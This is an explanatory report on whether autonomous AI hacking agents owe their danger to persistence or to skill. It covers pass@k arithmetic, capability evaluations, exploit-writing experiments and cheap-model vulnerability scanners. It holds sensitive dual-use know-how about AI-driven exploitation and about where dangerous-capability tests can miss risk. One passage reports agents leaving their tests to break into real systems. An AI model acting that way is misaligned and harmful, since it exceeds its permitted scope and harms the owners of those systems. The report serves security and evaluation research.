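# Persistence and skill as sources of advantage for autonomous hacking agents

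## Basic terms and the arithmetic of repeated tries

An autonomous hacking agent is a language model that runs software tools in a loop and acts on the results without a person approving each step. Such agents can now break into computer systems with little human help, and security researchers disagree about whether the danger comes mainly from their persistence or their skill. Persistence is an agent's ability to keep trying weaknesses that defenders already know about, around the clock and against many systems, long after a human attacker would have moved on. Skill here means what an agent can work out in one try, including weaknesses that nobody has described before.

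The disagreement matters for deciding which models need safeguards. Developers and governments rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something harmful enough to require safeguards. One obvious design is to give the model a very hard task and see whether it succeeds. This works if the danger comes from skill, but if it comes from persistence, a model of modest skill can do serious harm through repeated tries, and an evaluator who looks only at the hardest task may clear it.

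*AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an essay from the security firm TrustedSec, argues that AI makes it easy to keep trying attack paths that people already understand, but that a blocked path stays blocked however hard the model tries. The title refers to a video-game cheat for walking through walls.

### How a break-in proceeds

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes four stages that most attacks share. The attacker surveys the target for weaknesses, gets into a position to use one, uses it to gain access, and then pursues the attack's goal, such as copying data or disrupting the business. A determined attacker may go through these stages several times, each time starting further inside the target.

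A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. Many break-ins use only known weaknesses, which are published vulnerabilities, weak or leaked passwords, or exposed services that defenders already know how to fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers when someone finds or uses it. The entry *zero day attack* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also includes unknown flaws in hardware.

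According to an NCSC white paper, tools built for a special purpose usually become openly available once someone discovers their use, sometimes within days. The paper adds that attackers of every level tend to try such tools first, and that the tools work because so many organisations neglect basic security.

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word, and a token budget limits how many a model may use in one try. Much of the evidence about hacking agents comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security exercises in which the agent must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe the typical form in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. The agent gets a task description and some starter files, and submits the flag as its solution. Because the flag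 is either right or wrong, researchers can run the same task many times and count the successes.

### Persistence, depth and breadth

In this report, persistence means continuing to try after failure, at one target or across many. Security professionals use the word differently. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, defines it as keeping access to a system after getting in, despite restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions.

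An attacker can use depth, meaning many tries or one very long try at a single target, or breadth, meaning tries spread over many targets. This resembles an older distinction NCSC draws between targeted attacks, which single out one organisation and may take months to prepare, and un-targeted attacks, which hit as many devices or users as possible regardless of who owns the devices or who the users are. The two distinctions differ because a targeted attacker may also use breadth once inside an organisation. TrustedSec warns that an agent could use one foothold to reach ten thousand internal machines and look for the one with a gap in its defences.

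### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each try at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and that no try affects any other. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Researchers call this quantity pass@k. The table works it out for some invented success rates.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries | 1,000 tries |
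|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 33% | 86% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average when half the tasks have 2% and half have 0% | 1% | 9% | 32% | 49% | 50% |

In this formula, *p* stands for skill and *k* for persistence. While *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of the two, so an agent with a tenth of another's success rate per try can match it by trying ten times as often. Extra tries don't help with a task the model cannot do at all, where *p* is zero, so the average in the last row approaches 50% but never passes it. That limit is the skill ceiling, the success rate that a given model does not pass however often it tries.

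A very low success rate is hard to tell from zero. If a model fails a task 200 times in a row, an evaluator still cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a success rate of about 1.5% per try. A model that seems to lack the skill for a task in a short test may therefore succeed if given more tries.

Retrying individual steps also helps within a single long try. If an attack has five linked steps and each attempt at a step works half the time, an agent with one attempt per step completes the attack about 3% of the time. With up to three attempts per step, it succeeds about 51% of the time, with no gain in skill at any step.

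The same formula applies to breadth, where *p* is now the share of targets with a flaw the agent can already use. If 1 in 2,000 systems has some basic flaw, a single system is almost certainly safe from it. Across 10,000 systems, the chance that at least one has the flaw is about 99%, and the expected number is five. The agent needs only enough skill to recognise and use that flaw.

### What repeated sampling from language models shows

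Most research on large numbers of tries comes from outside security. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent tries at each problem in mathematics and programming, and recorded the share of problems that at least one try solved. The models are now old, but later work builds on the curves showing how this share grows with the number of tries. On a set of real bug reports from open-source software, one model solved 15.9% with one try and 56% with 250, more than the 43% that the best system of the time solved with a single try.

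The curves also show roughly how far extra tries can make up for less skill. Brown and colleagues plotted success against the logarithm of the number of tries and found that the curves for models of the same family had nearly the same shape but were shifted sideways. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's tries to reach the same level of success.

The same study found a skill ceiling in eight models from the Pythia family, which solved no competitive programming problems even with 10,000 tries at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. On mathematics problems, one of the smallest Pythia models went from 0.27% to 57% with repeated tries, though some of that gain may be lucky guessing, since only the final answer counted. These results suggest that a model can have a skill ceiling on one kind of task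 and still gain enormously from repetition on another.

Success across a whole set of tasks grows far more slowly than the simple formula suggests. A small model called Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. Had every problem been equally hard for it, 10,000 tries would have solved about 86%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the reason. On each separate problem, the chance of total failure does shrink exponentially, as the formula requires. The average over problems behaves differently if a small share of them have extremely low success rates, because these remain unsolved long after the rest have fallen. The average then follows a power law,

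−log(average success) ≈ *a* · *k*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and set of tasks. With *b* at 0.3, to take an invented value, ten times as many tries only halves the remaining shortfall. On a single task with a 2% success rate, going from 50 tries to 500 cuts the chance of failure from 36% to less than 0.01%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the link runs both ways, under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies a pile-up of tasks with success rates near zero. A slowly rising curve is thus what one should expect from a mixed set of tasks, and it is no sign that the model has reached its ceiling on each of them.

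Current models show the same unevenness. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) gave eleven agents four tries each at 250 tasks that involve finding and repairing planted vulnerabilities in real software. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67.1% of single tries and solved 79.2% of tasks at least once in four. If all tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 99%. GPT-6 Astra rose from 64.2% to only 72.8% because its results varied little between tries. It passed 138 tasks on all four tries and had mixed results on just 44. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, rose from 57.6% to 73.6%, overtaking GPT-6 Astra. Twenty tasks went unsolved by every agent on every try. Some failures may be refusals, since a try also counted as failed when a safety filter refused the request.

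These are defensive tasks, and for defenders one success in four is often not good enough. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time can be wide. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, an agent fully completed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight tries, but completed no task all eight times. An agent this unreliable would be poorly suited to bank work, but it could still be useful to an attacker who needs only one success.

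That use depends on knowing when a try has worked. Brown and colleagues found that on mathematics problems with no automatic check, going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the success rate of the methods they tested for picking out the right answer barely rose, from 40.50% to 41.41%. Hacking rarely has this difficulty because, as Wei and colleagues point out, an attacker can usually see success directly, through new access or data that should have been out of reach.

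Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, compared two ways to divide a fixed number of tries among problems. A model can stay on each problem until it solves it (depth) or give every unsolved problem one try in turn (breadth). They proved that if tries are independent, breadth solves more problems on average at any budget, whatever the mix of difficulty. Each failure is evidence that a problem is hard, so the next try is more likely to succeed on another problem. Their experiments covered coding, mathematics and general reasoning, not security. The result still shows why depth takes more tries per solved problem when success rates vary widely, and why someone who must solve one particular problem cannot benefit from moving on.

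### Why real tries are not independent

Given the same instructions, a model tends to produce similar attempts and repeat its mistakes. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, proposes using an "effective number of attempts" that is smaller than the actual number. The idea comes from survey statistics, where the usual correction divides the number of tries, *k*, by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between any two tries. At a correlation of only 0.1, fifty tries carry about as much information as eight or nine independent ones. The measure is crude, as *UpSkill* notes, but it correctly counts correlated tries as worth less than independent ones.

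Letting a model build on its earlier answers does not reliably fix this problem. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found that 53.8% of such runs on mathematics and game problems settled within four rounds into a set of answers they were unlikely to leave. Switching between two different models helped some of them leave it. Wei and colleagues saw a simpler form of this problem in CTF tasks, where their agent often sent the same command repeatedly without progress. A larger token budget does not help an agent in that state. Wei and colleagues also found that training a model on its own successes could increase its skill, raising its success rate on single tries, but make its tries more alike, so that it benefited less from persistence and did worse when allowed many tries.

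The formula can also underestimate an agent that learns between tries, just as it overestimates one that keeps repeating the same failed approach. When Wei and colleagues had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed CTF attempt, it solved more tasks than it did with the same number of blind repeats. Cooperation between agents can have a similar effect. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including exploit development. Separate teams of ten beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. Collaboration raised the average quality of an attempt, and keeping the teams apart preserved some variety between attempts. At equal cost, teams built on a fairly small model beat a frontier model on half the tasks.

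Defenders also react to repeated tries. Wei and colleagues distinguish settings that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own machine, from settings where earlier tries have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. The arithmetic of repeated tries applies almost unchanged in the first kind. For the second kind, they assume the attacker gets only one try, which is strict. Under a milder assumption, where each try succeeds 2% of the time and each failure carries a 5% chance of shutting the attacker out for good, the overall chance of success still never rises above 29%, however many tries the agent is willing to make. The defence causes this limit, so a test without defenders will miss it.

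Attempts on many different systems may not be independent either, because systems share software, settings and administrators. Suppose the 10,000 systems in the earlier example come in groups of ten with identical set-ups, so that a flaw in one is a flaw in all ten. The expected number of open systems is still five, but the chance that at least one is open falls from 99% to 39%. An attacker who does find a way into one system can use it on the other nine in its group.

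### Where the views part

Almost everyone can accept the arithmetic. The disagreement is over what values to put into it, and evidence can speak to most of that:

- How many real systems are open to known weaknesses? If enough are, breadth makes a modest agent dangerous whatever it would score on a hard task.
- When a model keeps failing at a hard task, is its success rate very low or zero? Tests with many more tries and larger budgets can help to tell these apart, and can show what each success costs once the failures are paid for.
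- Can search with little or no understanding find new vulnerabilities, or does that take skill? Software testers have run such searches for decades.
- In the break-ins that agents have actually carried out, what got them in? An agent that tried a thousand leaked passwords and an agent that found a zero-day support different conclusions.
- How far do lockouts, monitoring and repairs cut the number of useful tries?
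- Who gains more from cheap repetition? An attacker needs one vulnerability and a defender has to find and fix them all, but defenders can search their own systems as often as they like without anyone locking them out.

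## The view that persistence is the main advantage

The argument for persistence is older than AI agents. In January 2016 Rob Joyce, who then led the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a security conference that attackers can get into any large network without zero-days. "Persistence and focus will get you in," he said, as Engadget reported in *Zero-day exploits aren't as important to the NSA as you think* (2016). According to IBTimes UK, he added that other routes are "easier, less risky and quite often more productive". His remarks are good evidence that attackers don't need zero-days, but much weaker evidence that they don't need skill, because his own staff were experts.

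Agents make persistence cheap. People who see this as their main advantage make three claims that often run together, although each could be true without the others:

- Known weaknesses are enough. Most organisations have at least one, so an attacker has no need to discover anything.
- More tries bring more success. An agent keeps getting further against a target as its user pays for more tokens.
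- Skilled labour was what held attackers back. They left many systems alone because they had too few people to attack them, and agents remove that shortage.

Most organisations could be open to attack through known weaknesses even if repeated attempts on a well-protected target achieved nothing. If the agents' main advantage is skill, a shortage of labour could still have been the obstacle to attacks, because cheap expert agents would also relieve a shortage of human experts.

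### Known weaknesses are enough

Joyce's claim came up again in October 2026, after AI companies found that agents had gone outside their tests and into real systems. The Axios reporter Sam Sabin, in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (2026), asked security specialists what the agents had done. Jack Cable, who co-founded the security company Corridor and co-wrote a report on some of the incidents, called the hacks "quite rudimentary". He said AI models mostly exploit classes of vulnerability that defenders have "known about for decades" and know how to prevent. Michael Morgenstern of DayBlink Consulting said that none of the attacks were new, but that one person with AI can now run them at scale.

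If this view is right, the remedies are familiar. Sabin lists closing exposed services, replacing leaked passwords and access keys, installing updates and limiting who can access what. These steps still make many of the attacks harder.

Defenders can know about a class of vulnerability for decades without knowing about every instance of it. Programmers have long understood how a website can run a visitor's input as a command, but a particular website may have a flaw of this type that nobody has noticed. An agent that finds the flaw has discovered something new by a familiar method, whereas using a stolen password requires no such discovery. Cable's remark about classes therefore supports only the weaker claim that agents need no new kinds of attack, and applying the old kinds may still take considerable skill.

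The incidents are also a poor measure of what agents can do at their best. Some of the agents were working on everyday tasks unrelated to security and had no reason to try anything clever if a simple method worked. The simplicity of the hacks may therefore reflect the systems the agents came across as much as the agents' limits.

Evidence that most attackers in real break-ins needed a zero-day would count heavily against the claim. So would a finding that agents break into organisations that have fixed their known weaknesses about as often as into those that have not.

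### More tries bring more success

Drew Breunig, who writes about AI, made the best-known version of this claim in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026). Breunig calls finding exploits a "clearly defined, verifiable search problem", because the attacker is probing an existing system and can tell when a probe has worked. Such problems suit a model that can use millions of tokens on repeated attempts.

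The next step in the argument relies on *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had just published. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. One part of the evaluation was a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 linked steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

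Breunig concludes that if a model keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays, defenders must spend more tokens finding a system's flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. "You don't get points for being clever," Breunig writes. "You win by paying more." In the title, Breunig compares this to proof of work, which Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies use to decide who adds the next batch of transactions. Computers race to find a number that passes a simple check, and nobody has a better method than guessing, so whoever makes the most guesses wins most often.

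Breunig puts the cost at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten. Counting the seven failures, each success cost about $42,000. These are upper figures. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million that it wrote, so 100 million tokens cost $12,500 only if the model wrote all of them. Agents usually read far more than they write. If the model read nine-tenths of the tokens, an attempt would have cost $3,500. Prices have since dropped. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for the current model, so the upper figure would now be $4,000 per attempt.

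In Breunig's account, cheaper tokens do not help defenders much because attackers pay the lower price too. An attacker can afford to spend up to what an exploit is worth, and the defender has to spend more than that, whatever tokens cost.

Breunig then applies the argument to open-source software, suggesting that shared code may be safer than private replacements. After attackers tampered with some popular packages, a number of developers had argued for using coding agents to rewrite the functions they needed, so that they would depend less on other people's code. Breunig argues that if the companies that rely on a library pay to have agents search it for flaws, the library will probably receive more scrutiny than any one of them could afford for a private replacement. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, restated the point in terms of cost,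 arguing that all the users of a library share the benefit of tokens that anyone spends on securing it.

Breunig concedes that a widely used library is also a more valuable target, so attackers spend more on it. Since their spending and the amount users could jointly spend on defense both grow with the number of users, open source has the advantage only if users actually pay to search for flaws rather than each leaving it to the others.

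Breunig expects software companies in general to add a third stage of work, "hardening", after development and review. Agents would look for exploits until the budget runs out, and money would replace human effort as the limit. This forecast may leave out the work of fixing the bugs that agents find. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that Mozilla counted 271 bugs found by Mythos in a single version of Firefox, and argues that defenders are now limited by how quickly they can fix what they find.

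Breunig's argument is weakest where it moves from the AISI test to the rule about spending. AISI designed its range so that a full attack was possible, so more tokens could always bring an agent closer to completing it. A carefully secured system may offer no path to a full attack. The range also had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize agents for actions that would have set off alarms.

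The results also depended on the model. With the same limit of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, completed 16. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). "You win by paying more" is a fair description when both sides have equally good models, but a side with a better model can win while paying less. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, rejects the analogy altogether because, he argues, repeated runs eventually stop finding anything new and the model's intelligence becomes the limit.

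Breunig was drawing on someone else's test, but the security researcher Sean Heelan had reached a similar view in January 2026 from his own experiments, described in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Heelan built agents on two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and asked them to write exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Nobody had published an exploit for this flaw, so the agents had none to copy. The task had six versions, with different protections and goals. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

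The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded at all six versions and Opus 4.5 at four, mostly in under an hour. The hardest version took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan ran alongside it. As the tasks got harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, and he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models' ability.

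Heelan cautions that success against QuickJS does not prove that agents could do the same to a major browser, because QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. Heelan also notes that the exploits did not defeat any protection in a generally new way. They relied on gaps that human exploit writers already use, although the agents combined them in a new way.

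Heelan forecasts from these results that hacking will become "industrialised", meaning that a group's ability to write exploits and break into networks would depend on how many tokens it can process over time, and no longer on how many hackers it employs. He sets two conditions for this. An agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which takes some basic skill, and it must have a fast and accurate way to check whether it has succeeded. Exploit writing meets both, since an exploit either lets its user do something forbidden or does not.

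Heelan is less sure about attacks on live networks, which an attacker cannot reset after a wrong move. He says his experiments provide less information about this work, which includes getting in, moving between machines and taking data out. He suggests watching a legitimate job with the same difficulty, that of engineers who keep large online services running. They can also make mistakes they cannot undo, such as deleting a live database. If companies successfully sell agents that do this job, agents can probably do much of a hacker's work inside a network as well.

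Models have improved since Heelan's tests. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits as a step change over earlier models. This makes Heelan's forecast about exploit writing more plausible, but the improvement came with a new model, so it reflects greater skill at least as much as greater spending.

A fair test of the claim would give the same model increasingly large budgets against a hard target. If success levelled off while a better model or a person could still find vulnerabilities, the claim would be wrong for that kind of target. If success levelled off because no flaws were left, that would be good for defenders and would not contradict Breunig's argument. Breunig also makes the argument conditional on models not reaching diminishing returns. Heelan has urged AI developers to run such a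 test by using billions of tokens on targets like Firefox and the Linux kernel and publishing how many exploits result, even if there are none.

### Skilled labour was what held attackers back

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, state the labour claim as a simple economic model. For a criminal who wants money, the value of an attack is

(profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit.

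The last term has mostly consisted of skilled people's time, and it does not shrink in proportion to the number of users. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software and ignored less popular software, even though it is easier to attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker expects to make $1 per user and the skilled work costs $50,000. Only programs with more than 50,000 users are then worth attacking. If an agent can do the work for $500, the threshold falls to 500 users.

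Attackers also had to choose between targeting many victims and studying each one closely, because studying millions of victims individually would have taken far too many people. Carlini and colleagues expect agents to remove this trade-off.

Their economic model also explains why an attacker can tolerate an unreliable agent. If a tenth of the attempted exploits fail because the agent imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value. When Carlini and colleagues wrote this in May 2025, they thought models were not yet good at finding zero-days in popular software. Models have since become good at it, but the economic argument never depended on that weakness. The argument is narrower than Heelan's forecast. Carlini and colleagues apply it only to criminals seeking money, because they think states that mount sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they need, whereas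 Heelan expects tokens to become the limit for states as well.

Thomas Ptacek, who worked for 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, describes the same shortage in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), which argues that a "scarcity of elite attention" has protected much of the world's software. The best researchers study browsers and phones, which are valuable and bring prestige. Few study routers, printers and the other networked equipment found in every hospital chain and regional bank, some of which a technician has to update in person. An agent "never gets bored", so Ptacek expects attackers to stop choosing targets carefully and aim at everything.

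Ptacek also attributes much of a leading model's success to the knowledge it starts with, which covers a vast amount of source code and every documented type of bug. On this account, agents end the shortage because they are skilled as well as tireless.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier take a similar position in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). They argue that an agent can be useful without being better than a human hacker, and that it needs to excel in only one of four dimensions: speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Roughly, scale is how many operations it can run at once, scope is how much of an attack it can handle by itself, and sophistication is how advanced its methods are. Persistence depends mainly on speed and scale, so an agent with unremarkable methods could still be dangerous.

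Yet Adkins and colleagues also treat sophistication as important. They write that agents already rival and sometimes surpass elite hackers in sophistication, and will probably come to excel in all four dimensions. Their main worry is that AI will let average criminals buy expertise that is now rare. That worry is about the availability of skilled labour, and would hold even if agents gave up easily.

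In the blog post *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), MalwareTech argues that most attackers have so far not adopted generative AI, and that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that struck in 2017, could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. Ordinary software automated simple, repetitive attacks long ago, so if agents save attackers labour, they do so mainly in work that calls for some judgement, such as reading unfamiliar code or adapting an attack to one victim. Carlini and colleagues also expect the change in this kind of work.

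Criminals may be late to adopt agents, so slow adoption does not refute the labour claim. There would be strong evidence against the claim if groups using agents reached no more victims than before and still attacked only the most popular software. In that case, something other than a shortage of skilled people would be limiting them, such as the difficulty of turning access into money.

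## The view that the model's skill sets the limit

In an April 2026 reply to Breunig, Sanfilippo argued against comparing the search for bugs to proof of work, because more attempts don't guarantee that a model will find a bug. With enough guesses, a computer mining Bitcoin will find a number that passes the check, so the side with more computing power eventually wins. Separate runs of a model try different ideas, but a piece of code can behave in only so many ways, and a given model has only so many ideas about it. Once the runs have used these up, only a more intelligent model can find more. Sanfilippo predicted that "better models, and faster access to such models, will win."

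### Why more runs might stop helping

Sanfilippo's argument applies the skill ceiling to individual flaws. Suppose one run of a model finds flaw *i* in a program with probability *p*ᵢ. After *M* independent runs, the number of different flaws the model can expect to have found is the sum, over all the flaws, of

1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*M*.

As *M* grows, this sum approaches the number of flaws for which *p*ᵢ is above zero. In a hypothetical program with 20 flaws, a weaker model has a 5% chance per run of finding each of eight flaws and no chance of finding the other twelve. After 100 runs it finds 7.95 flaws on average, and further runs would find almost nothing more. A stronger model with the same 5% chance for each of 14 flaws finds about nine on average after only 20 runs, which is more than the eight the weaker model can ever find.

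A language model's output is partly random, so its chance of finding the right answer is rarely exactly zero. Sanfilippo's argument still holds if that chance is so small that no affordable number of runs would make success likely. Sanfilippo and Breunig therefore disagree about how many real flaws a given model is that unlikely to find.

Sanfilippo's example is a 27-year-old bug that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug, since fixed, let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Seeing it requires combining three facts. First, the code checked only one end of a range of numbers sent by another computer, which was normally harmless. Second, the code would use a record it had just deleted if a single number was both low and high, which looked impossible. Third, the code compared numbers incorrectly when they were extremely far apart.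 Because of the missing check, an attacker could send a number so distant that the code treated it as both low and high, and then used the deleted record.

Repeated runs could find a bug that requires noticing three facts. If a model had an independent 10% chance of noticing each fact, one run in a thousand would find all three, and a thousand runs would have a 63% chance of success. But Sanfilippo claims that weaker models cannot work out how the facts fit together, however often they run. He tried weak models on the code and found that they flagged the missing check or the faulty comparison without identifying why the two together caused the bug. He invites doubters to repeat the test with GPT-OSS-120b, a cheap model that anyone can download.

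Sanfilippo also observes that stronger models raise fewer false alarms, so they are less likely to report this bug until they are strong enough to understand it. A weak model's correct answer is therefore little evidence that it understands the bug, unless it also gives the right reasons and doesn't report bugs in sound code.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's researchers announced the OpenBSD bug on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical, including zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities it found had not yet been fixed, so the researchers could describe only a few. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89%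 of them.

The OpenBSD search used persistence as well as skill. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs for under $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. They told each agent to concentrate on a different file, so the runs spread across the code more than they repeated attempts at one spot. The model still had to be able to recognise the bug when it reached the right file.

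The other showcased bug had been in FreeBSD, another operating system, for 17 years. FreeBSD's network file-sharing code copied a stranger's data into a space too small to hold it, a familiar programming mistake. Exploiting it took more ingenuity because the model had to split the attack into parts to fit the available space. The exploit gave an outsider complete control of the machine. After the initial request, no person helped the model find the bug or write the exploit.

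Carlini and colleagues also compared models at equal persistence. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the lowest level in at most 175 cases, the second in about 100 and the third only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest levels and took full control of ten programs. In a separate test on Firefox bugs that Mozilla had already fixed, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the experiment.

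These comparisons show a large difference in skill per attempt, but not that Opus 4.6 had reached a ceiling. Its success rate on the Firefox bugs was very low but above zero, so more attempts would have produced more exploits, though perhaps only for the easiest bugs. The other test used a single run at each entry point, so it cannot show what a thousand runs would have achieved.

Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit. It did write exploits that let someone take over a machine on which they had an ordinary account. Nearly a dozen of these combined two to four vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues blame the remote failures on Linux's layered defences. They also warn that persistence overcomes defences that only make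 an attack tedious, because models working at scale "grind through these tedious steps quickly", but they say hard barriers still work.

Anthropic first released the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers under Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues say the aim was to let defenders secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. The restricted release alone is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead the model was.

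### The AISLE tests

Within days, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE challenged the idea that such findings needed a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argued that "the moat" in AI security is "the system, not the model", meaning that a company's lasting advantage comes from the software and expertise around the model. Fort had a commercial interest in this conclusion because AISLE sells such a system, which competes with Anthropic's approach.

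Fort took the function, or self-contained piece of code, that held each showcased bug and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it. The models had no tools, so they could not run anything. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, detected the FreeBSD bug. On the OpenBSD bug, only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the core chain of reasoning, and it proposed essentially the fix OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2 worked out part of the reasoning. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD bug well, called the OpenBSD code "robust".

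Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, treated these results as a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique. Critics replied that Fort had already done the hardest part by picking out the right code. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Some prompts also contained hints, such as advice to consider what happens when numbers grow so large that they wrap around, which in the OpenBSD case points to the faulty comparison.

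Sanfilippo recommended GPT-OSS-120b for showing that weak models cannot understand the bug, but the model did connect the facts when given the right function. This result casts doubt on Sanfilippo's explanation, because the model seems able to combine the facts once it is directed to them. It does not show that the model would find the bug unaided.

Critics also objected that small models raise too many false alarms. After Fort published the tests, Chase Brower pointed out on X that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the fixed FreeBSD code. Fort then gave the fixed code to six models, three times each, and they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that called all code vulnerable would also have passed the original FreeBSD test, so the score of eight out of eight is much weaker evidence of skill than it appears.

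Recently fixed code is an unusually hard test because it closely resembles the vulnerable version. But even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a search. If one function in 10,000 has a serious flaw and a model wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, someone has to check about 100 false alarms for every real flaw.

### Scanning without being told where to look

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered both objections with a simple scanner that gives every file in a codebase to a small model. The model writes a note on what each file does, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times with instructions to be sceptical. Most of the work used GPT-5.4-nano, which cost about a hundredth as much per token as Mythos Preview.

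Fort first tried the scanner on the single file containing the FreeBSD bug. GPT-5.4-nano found the bug in two of three runs and GPT-OSS-120b in all three. The extra review also seems to have reduced false alarms about the fixed code, which fell from four in nine runs to one in nine for the three models Fort used in both sets of tests.

The scanner then searched the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after its review, and Fort's team used coding assistants to check the 30 to 40 ranked highest. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. Model fees for the entire project, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, were under $100, not counting the work of the people who checked the results.

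This is good evidence that breadth can make up for limited skill in finding flaws. A cheap model that reads everything can find bugs that experts and more capable tools have missed for decades. However, Fort does not claim that the scan found the OpenBSD bug again. When Fort's team tested the scanner on vulnerabilities AISLE had already found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it reliably detected only a handful, and there were some that no model found. Fort expects such a simple scanner to miss many of AISLE's more complex discoveries.

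### What the dispute settles about finding flaws

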